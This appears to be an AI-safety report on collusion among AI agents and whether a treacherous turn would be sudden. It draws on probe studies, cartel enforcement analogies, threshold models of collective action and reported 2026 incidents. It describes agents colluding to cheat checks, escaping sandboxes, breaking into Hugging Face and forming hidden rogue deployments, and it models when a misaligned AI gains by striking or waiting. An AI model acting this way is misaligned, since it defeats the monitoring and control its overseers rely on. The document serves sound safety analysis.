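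The most encouraging result concerns goals that come from training, the kind a treacherous turn requires. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave them no instruction to collude. Their probes scored 0.995 at identifying these agents, even from messages written before the agents had argued for their goal in public. However, the probes might have detected some other trace of this deliberate training, and a goal that arose by accident could look different.

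### What cartel enforcement suggests

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, ask which methods used against cartels might work on AI agents. One of the most successful is to waive the penalty for the first member that confesses. When the truck maker MAN revealed a European price-fixing cartel, it avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members paid €2.93 billion in total.

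The offer of immunity works by making each member doubt the others. Suppose two colluding agents each expect to gain 4 if both stay silent and to lose 30 if only the other reports. An agent that reports gets immunity and ends with 0. Staying silent is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 88% sure its partner will too. If humans add a reward of 3 for reporting, it must be more than 97% sure. If the reward is above 4, reporting is better even if the partner is certain to stay silent.

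Immunity alone may achieve very little when the AIs are copies of one model. If each copy knows that the other will decide as it does, neither has to fear that the other will confess alone, and only a reward larger than the gain from colluding would persuade them to report. Humans would also have to make the reward credible, as with the deals that Redwood Research proposed. If developers reward reports in training, agents could learn to report made-up plots, so the reward should depend on evidence that humans can check.

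Agencies also rotate their staff so that inspectors don't become too close to those they inspect. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tried something similar with agents in Shi and colleagues' reviewing task. After a pair had begun approving each other's work without the full log, Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer. If the reward had stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still broke it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer usually learned to collude as well. Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 trials.

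Audits had mixed results. When Cahyono penalised each improper approval and sent the agents a message naming the violation, collusion fell from 83% of rounds to 19% with one model, but only from 100% to 82% and 86% with the other two. The habit depended on the agents' memories. When Cahyono erased both agents' memories after the reward had stopped, they returned to the rule every time. An inspector can't erase a human cartel's memories, so AI agents should be easier to reform in this respect.

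Removing the cause of the collusion worked best. After Cahyono lifted the message limit so that the full log could get through, agents that had been colluding accepted deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases. They had been ignoring a rule they could not satisfy, not covering up each other's mistakes. The July agents also began by looking for ways around impossible tasks, so checking that tasks are possible may prevent some collusion with less effort than monitoring.

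Punishment is harder to transfer from cartels to AIs. Idowu and colleagues note that a court can trace a cartel's decisions to particular people, but it is hard to tell which part of a model's training produced a collusive outcome. Developers can also copy or slightly alter a model at almost no cost, so a ban on one version may achieve little if a nearly identical one replaces it the next day.

It is also harder to tell whether AI agents have colluded than whether people have. When five human inspectors all overlook the same fault, people reasonably suspect a bribe. Five AI inspectors might all overlook it because they learned from similar data. Molinari and Bettineschi had a similar problem with a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share internally but the other agents don't. The detector scored 0.92 when all the agents had the same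 role. When they had different roles, such as one developer and three reviewers, it scored 0.52, little better than guessing, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts.

Humans could help separate the two explanations by planting the same faults in work from an agent the monitor knows well and in work from an unfamiliar agent. If the monitor misses 10% of the faults in both, it probably has a blind spot. If it misses 10% of the faults in the unfamiliar agent's work but 40% in the familiar agent's, it is protecting the familiar agent, or at least trusting it too much. The comparison is informative only if the monitor can't tell planted faults from real ones.

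## Whether the turn would still be sudden

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI gives no warning because it alone decides when to act, and it waits until it can win. If an attempt needs many systems, one of them may act too soon, or humans may notice them trying to find one another. But uprisings that no one could have won alone have brought down governments within weeks, surprising almost everyone.

### Attempts that come too early

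Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success, and a misaligned AI will strike only if it thinks the chance is above 50%. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A single AI will overestimate its chances by enough to strike about 2% of the time. Among 100 AIs that make independent estimates, there is a 90% chance that at least one will. The first to act is usually the most overconfident, so its attempt will probably fail.

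*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect errors of this size. AI systems can be excellent at some things and very weak at others, so an AI may misjudge whether it has everything a takeover requires. An AI may also make a clumsy attempt out of desperation if it expects developers to change its values before it is strong enough to succeed.

Competition among AIs can also mean that an AI's chance of winning falls as it waits. Suppose there is only one ambitious AI today, with a 1% chance of defeating humans, and that any ambitious AIs existing when humans are defeated would fight for control with equal chances. If the first AI's chance against humans doubles each year while the number of ambitious AIs grows by half, then in six years it has a 64% chance against humans and is one of about 11 contenders. Its overall chance has risen from 1%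 to nearly 6%, so it does better to wait. If instead its chance against humans grows by half each year and the number of ambitious AIs doubles, its overall chance falls to 0.2% over the same period, so it does better to strike today.

On this argument, the AIs that improve slowly have the most reason to strike early and are also the most likely to fail. If ten of them each try with a 1% chance of success, there is about a 90% chance that all ten fail and humans get ten warnings. However, this assumes that every new AI is a rival. If the new AIs are copies or successors with the same aims, they are allies, and an AI loses nothing by waiting for them. Early failures are therefore much more likely in a mixed population than in a single family of models.

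### Warnings that people miss

AIs that have to find one another leave traces. OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes in their shared store since May 2026, and staff noticed message boards twice before the July attack. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, dates the agents' use of the German wiki to mid-June, about three weeks before the main July board. Researchers quoted there say activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened. Anderson describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

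A trace helps only if someone understands it and acts on it. If each trace has a 5% chance of leading to a serious response, four traces lead to at least one such response only 19% of the time, while 60 traces do so 95% of the time. The public might not have learned of the July group if it had stayed inside OpenAI. People outside the company noticed the break-in at Hugging Face, which MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes as reconnaissance for the much larger project of fooling the scorer.

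Failures should also lead humans to tighten security, but how much humans learn from each one matters a lot. Suppose the first attempt has a 20% chance of success and AIs keep trying. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance, the overall chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 35%. If each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by only a tenth, the overall chance is 88%.

OpenAI's early responses look closer to the second case. According to *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, the company kept patching one model's sandbox, and the model repeatedly found another way out. OpenAI responded more strongly to the attack itself, announcing changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said the right response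 was to act as if the incident had happened to his own company. Humans may therefore learn more from one large public failure than from many small private ones.

### How a crowd tips

The standard account of sudden collective action comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considered people who each join in once enough others have. He called the number of others a person needs to see join first a threshold. This report uses the term "joining point" instead, to distinguish it from the number of systems an attempt needs to succeed.

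His best-known example has 100 people with joining points of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 acts alone, which brings in the person at 1. Two people are now acting, which brings in the person at 2, and eventually all 100 join. If one person's joining point changes from 1 to 2, the person at 0 still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody follows.

The two groups are almost identical, and an observer could not tell them apart by questioning a sample of their members. The members' willingness to act can also be a poor guide to what a group will do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that if everyone needs just one other person to go first, nobody acts, even though they are all much more willing than the average member of the group of 100 that rose up.

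A lone failed attempt is therefore hard to interpret. It might mean that the other systems are loyal, or that the group was one member short of a mass defection. Slow change can also have a sudden effect. Suppose one of 100 systems will defect only once 1 other has, another only once 2 others have, and so on up to 100. None of them defects. If each becomes slightly more willing and needs one fewer, all 100 defect.

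The economist Timur Kuran used a similar idea to explain revolutions that surprised even the people who took part. Opponents of a repressive government pretend to support it, and each sees only the others' pretence, so opposition can grow unseen for years. Then some small event leads a few people to speak openly, others discover they are not alone, and the government's apparent support vanishes. Macy and Evtushenko mention the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union as surprises that Kuran's work helps to explain.

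In Granovetter's model, people follow their joining points exactly. Macy and Evtushenko added a little randomness, so that simulated people sometimes acted too early or failed to act on time. This made the group's behaviour more predictable, because someone acting early could fill a gap in the chain. In the group where only one person acted, one more person acting early is enough to bring in everyone else. If each of the 99 people waiting has a 1% chance of acting early in each round, at least one does so in 63% of rounds. In a group of 1,000 with the same gap, at least one does so in almost every round.

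Language models also choose partly at random, so a large population of agents will produce stray acts. Some will be the harmless failures that people hope for as warnings, but one could start a mass defection. Whether it does depends on the other agents' joining points, which observers can't learn from the stray act unless those agents respond.

### How AI systems differ from crowds

Copies of one model probably have similar joining points, so they lack the differences in willingness that let a crowd grow one person at a time. Suppose 100 copies each need to see 30 others act before joining. If only two or three act, no others follow, and humans see a few isolated failures. But if some event makes 30 copies act at once, the other 70 follow in the next step. Copies would therefore stay quiet for longer than a varied crowd and then turn faster.

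AI systems can also respond to one another much faster than people can. The chain of 100 people adds one person per round, so at one round a day it takes more than three months, and the police have time to arrest the first few. At one round a minute, it takes less than two hours. In July, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of the first agent's success, while Hugging Face took about two days to lock out the last of them.

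The revolutions Kuran describes surprised even the people who took part, because they couldn't see one another's real opinions. A copy of an AI can guess well what other copies would do by considering its own inclinations, so a turn by copies might surprise only the humans. Shared training could also help different models predict one another. Anderson expects future models to be trained on accounts of the July incident, which describe how readily agents joined.

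But humans can test AI systems in a way that no dictator can test his subjects. They can tell one copy that ten others have defected, tell fresh copies that 30 or 50 have, and repeat this thousands of times to see how many defections it takes before a copy joins. A model that recognised the test could hide that number, but testers would at least be looking for it. An ordinary test of a lone copy shows only what it does when nobody else has acted.

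### Whether similar AIs would all wait

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thinks similar AIs would probably give no warning before turning against humans. In the GPT-3-era discussion of *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, he argues that a deceptive AI acts too early when it might lose its chance by waiting, because another AI could act first or developers could replace it with a system that has different aims. If all the AIs share the same aims, neither event is a threat, so they can wait for the best moment and defect together.

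A critic in the discussion objected that a sudden turn requires a jump in the AIs' combined ability, from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a takeover. If that ability grew gradually, smaller deceptions should come first, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money.

Another participant replied that Hubinger's argument requires AIs to become good at deceiving people, and at judging whether a takeover would work, before they can take over, but it doesn't require a jump. Such AIs would hold back until an attempt was likely to succeed. They would also avoid most smaller deceptions, because humans would shut them down afterwards.

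The July agents could have passed their test within hours, but spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't have. At least in that case, they were much better at hacking than at judging their own situation, which makes clumsy early attempts more likely. That gap may not last, since the agents' mistake was reasonable given what they had read about the test.

The participants also disagreed about what a warning is. One meant an event that killed someone or cost millions of dollars. The critic would count anything that could bring experts to agree about the danger, even a problem that developers caught during training. Under the stricter definition, there could be many signs of trouble but no warnings.

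### What failed attempts leave behind

Removing the rogue groups that people detect makes such groups rarer, but a larger share of those that remain are careful. Suppose there are 90 careless groups and 10 careful ones, and each clean-up removes 90% of the careless groups and 30% of the careful ones. After two clean-ups, about six groups are left, and about five of those are careful. People are much safer for the moment, but if the survivors multiply back to 100 groups, about 84 will be careful, compared with 10 at the start.

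Anderson makes a broader argument of this kind, which loosely follows one by Hu and Mallen. He expects groups of rogue agents to have more ambitious aims than the agents they form from, for three reasons:

- **Formation.** Agents with ambitious goals recruit more helpers, as described earlier. As models improve, the agents that still get stuck alone will be the ones attempting the most.
- **Drift.** Agents in a group may occasionally pick up new goals. An ambitious goal gives an agent more reason to influence the others, so it should spread further.
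- **Selection.** Groups that survive clean-ups and accidents will tend to be better hidden as well as more persistent.

Anderson accepts that the evidence from the July incident is mixed. Most of the agents looked for others after getting stuck, as he would expect, but their goal did not drift towards anything more ambitious than passing the test. He also says that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones when agents try equally hard to spread both.

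Selection needs something to pass from one group to the next. In an essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counts three secret groups of agents at OpenAI in three months, each emerging from the remains of the one before. The agents of 19 July used work that earlier agents had left and got the test system to load easier target programs, which those agents had tried and failed to do.

But the habit of forming groups seems to have come mainly from the model's training, which a clean-up doesn't change. If each new group starts from the same model, it should be about as careless as the last. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says the agents of 19 July made so much noise after gaining administrator access that OpenAI's security team shut them down very quickly. None of the three successive groups had been good at hiding from humans.

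Training could favour concealment more strongly than clean-ups do. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 1,000 training runs, 80 times openly and 20 times discreetly. A monitor catches only the open cheating. If developers delete those 80 runs and train on the rest, they still reward the discreet cheating in the other 20. Cotra recommends fixing the tasks that rewarded cheating, and perhaps going back to a version of the model from before the problem began.

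She also worries about what companies do with a model after an incident. If they shelve it and try a slightly different training method, they may settle on one that only keeps the problem from showing. Shelving the July research model also stopped outsiders from running experiments on it, such as giving it impossible tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. They could have learned what made the agents form a group, and so how to prevent it from happening again.

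### The clearest warning so far

Cotra thinks the July incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". As Platformer reports, she wrote in August that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that starts with agents taking over an AI company. She also thought that leading agents could probably establish a "rogue deployment" within six months. This would be a group of agents that no human had started or was watching, running secretly on a company's computers.

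This concerned only the first step, though some readers took it as a forecast of a takeover within six months. Cotra described the later steps in her interview with Patel. The hidden agents could recruit each new model as it finished training, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its research to AI and rely on compromised systems to check it. Eventually the agents might control the company's work, and governments might depend on its products. If there were five later steps, each 70% likely once the one before it had happened, the first step would lead to all five about 17% of the time.

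A takeover of this kind would take the agents months, during which they could make mistakes. It would still seem sudden to humans, who might see nothing until late in the process.

Cotra expects less clarity in future mainly because the July agents hardly thought about humans. She suspects this was an accident of what they had read. The paper on their test described an automated check, so they worked on fooling that. If it had described people reading the records, she thinks they might have put the same effort into fooling people, for instance by reading staff messages to find out whether anyone had noticed them. She doubts this would have been harder than what they actually did.

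The next incident could also be harder to investigate, because future models may stop reasoning in readable English. Investigators would then depend even more on other AIs to explain what happened, and those AIs make so many ordinary mistakes that deliberate omissions would not stand out.

Others read the incident differently. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes an expert, Buckley, who is wary of the word "rogue". Buckley says the models had no agenda of their own, and that people built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some of the usual security and underestimated the models. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar complaint about talk of AI "civilizations" in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* He calls the explanation for the swarm "relatively mundane" and says that stories about AI going rogue concern one specific type of AI system.

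These are good reasons not to treat the July agents as plotters, but they are less reassuring about the next group, because ordinary causes are likely to recur. Companies will keep setting tests that reward success, and some will be impossible by mistake. The doubters have a stronger point about how far agents still have to go. "More than halfway" was Cotra's impression, not a measurement, and what remains includes hiding from humans for months, which no group of agents is known to have done.

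Another doubt is that a very large hidden group would be difficult to sustain, because computing power is scarce and expensive and somebody should notice if agents are stealing it. But Cotra has in mind between 100 and 10,000 agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands for a single test. If it launched 20,000, a hidden group of 100 would be half a percent of that.

More warnings have followed since August, including the wiki and the agents at Google DeepMind that coordinated to cheat. These are evidence against any claim that July would be the last warning, but not against Cotra's claim that it might be the clearest. Her six-month forecast runs until late February 2027. But if the forecast concerns agents that nobody can see, seeing none by then would not show that it was wrong.
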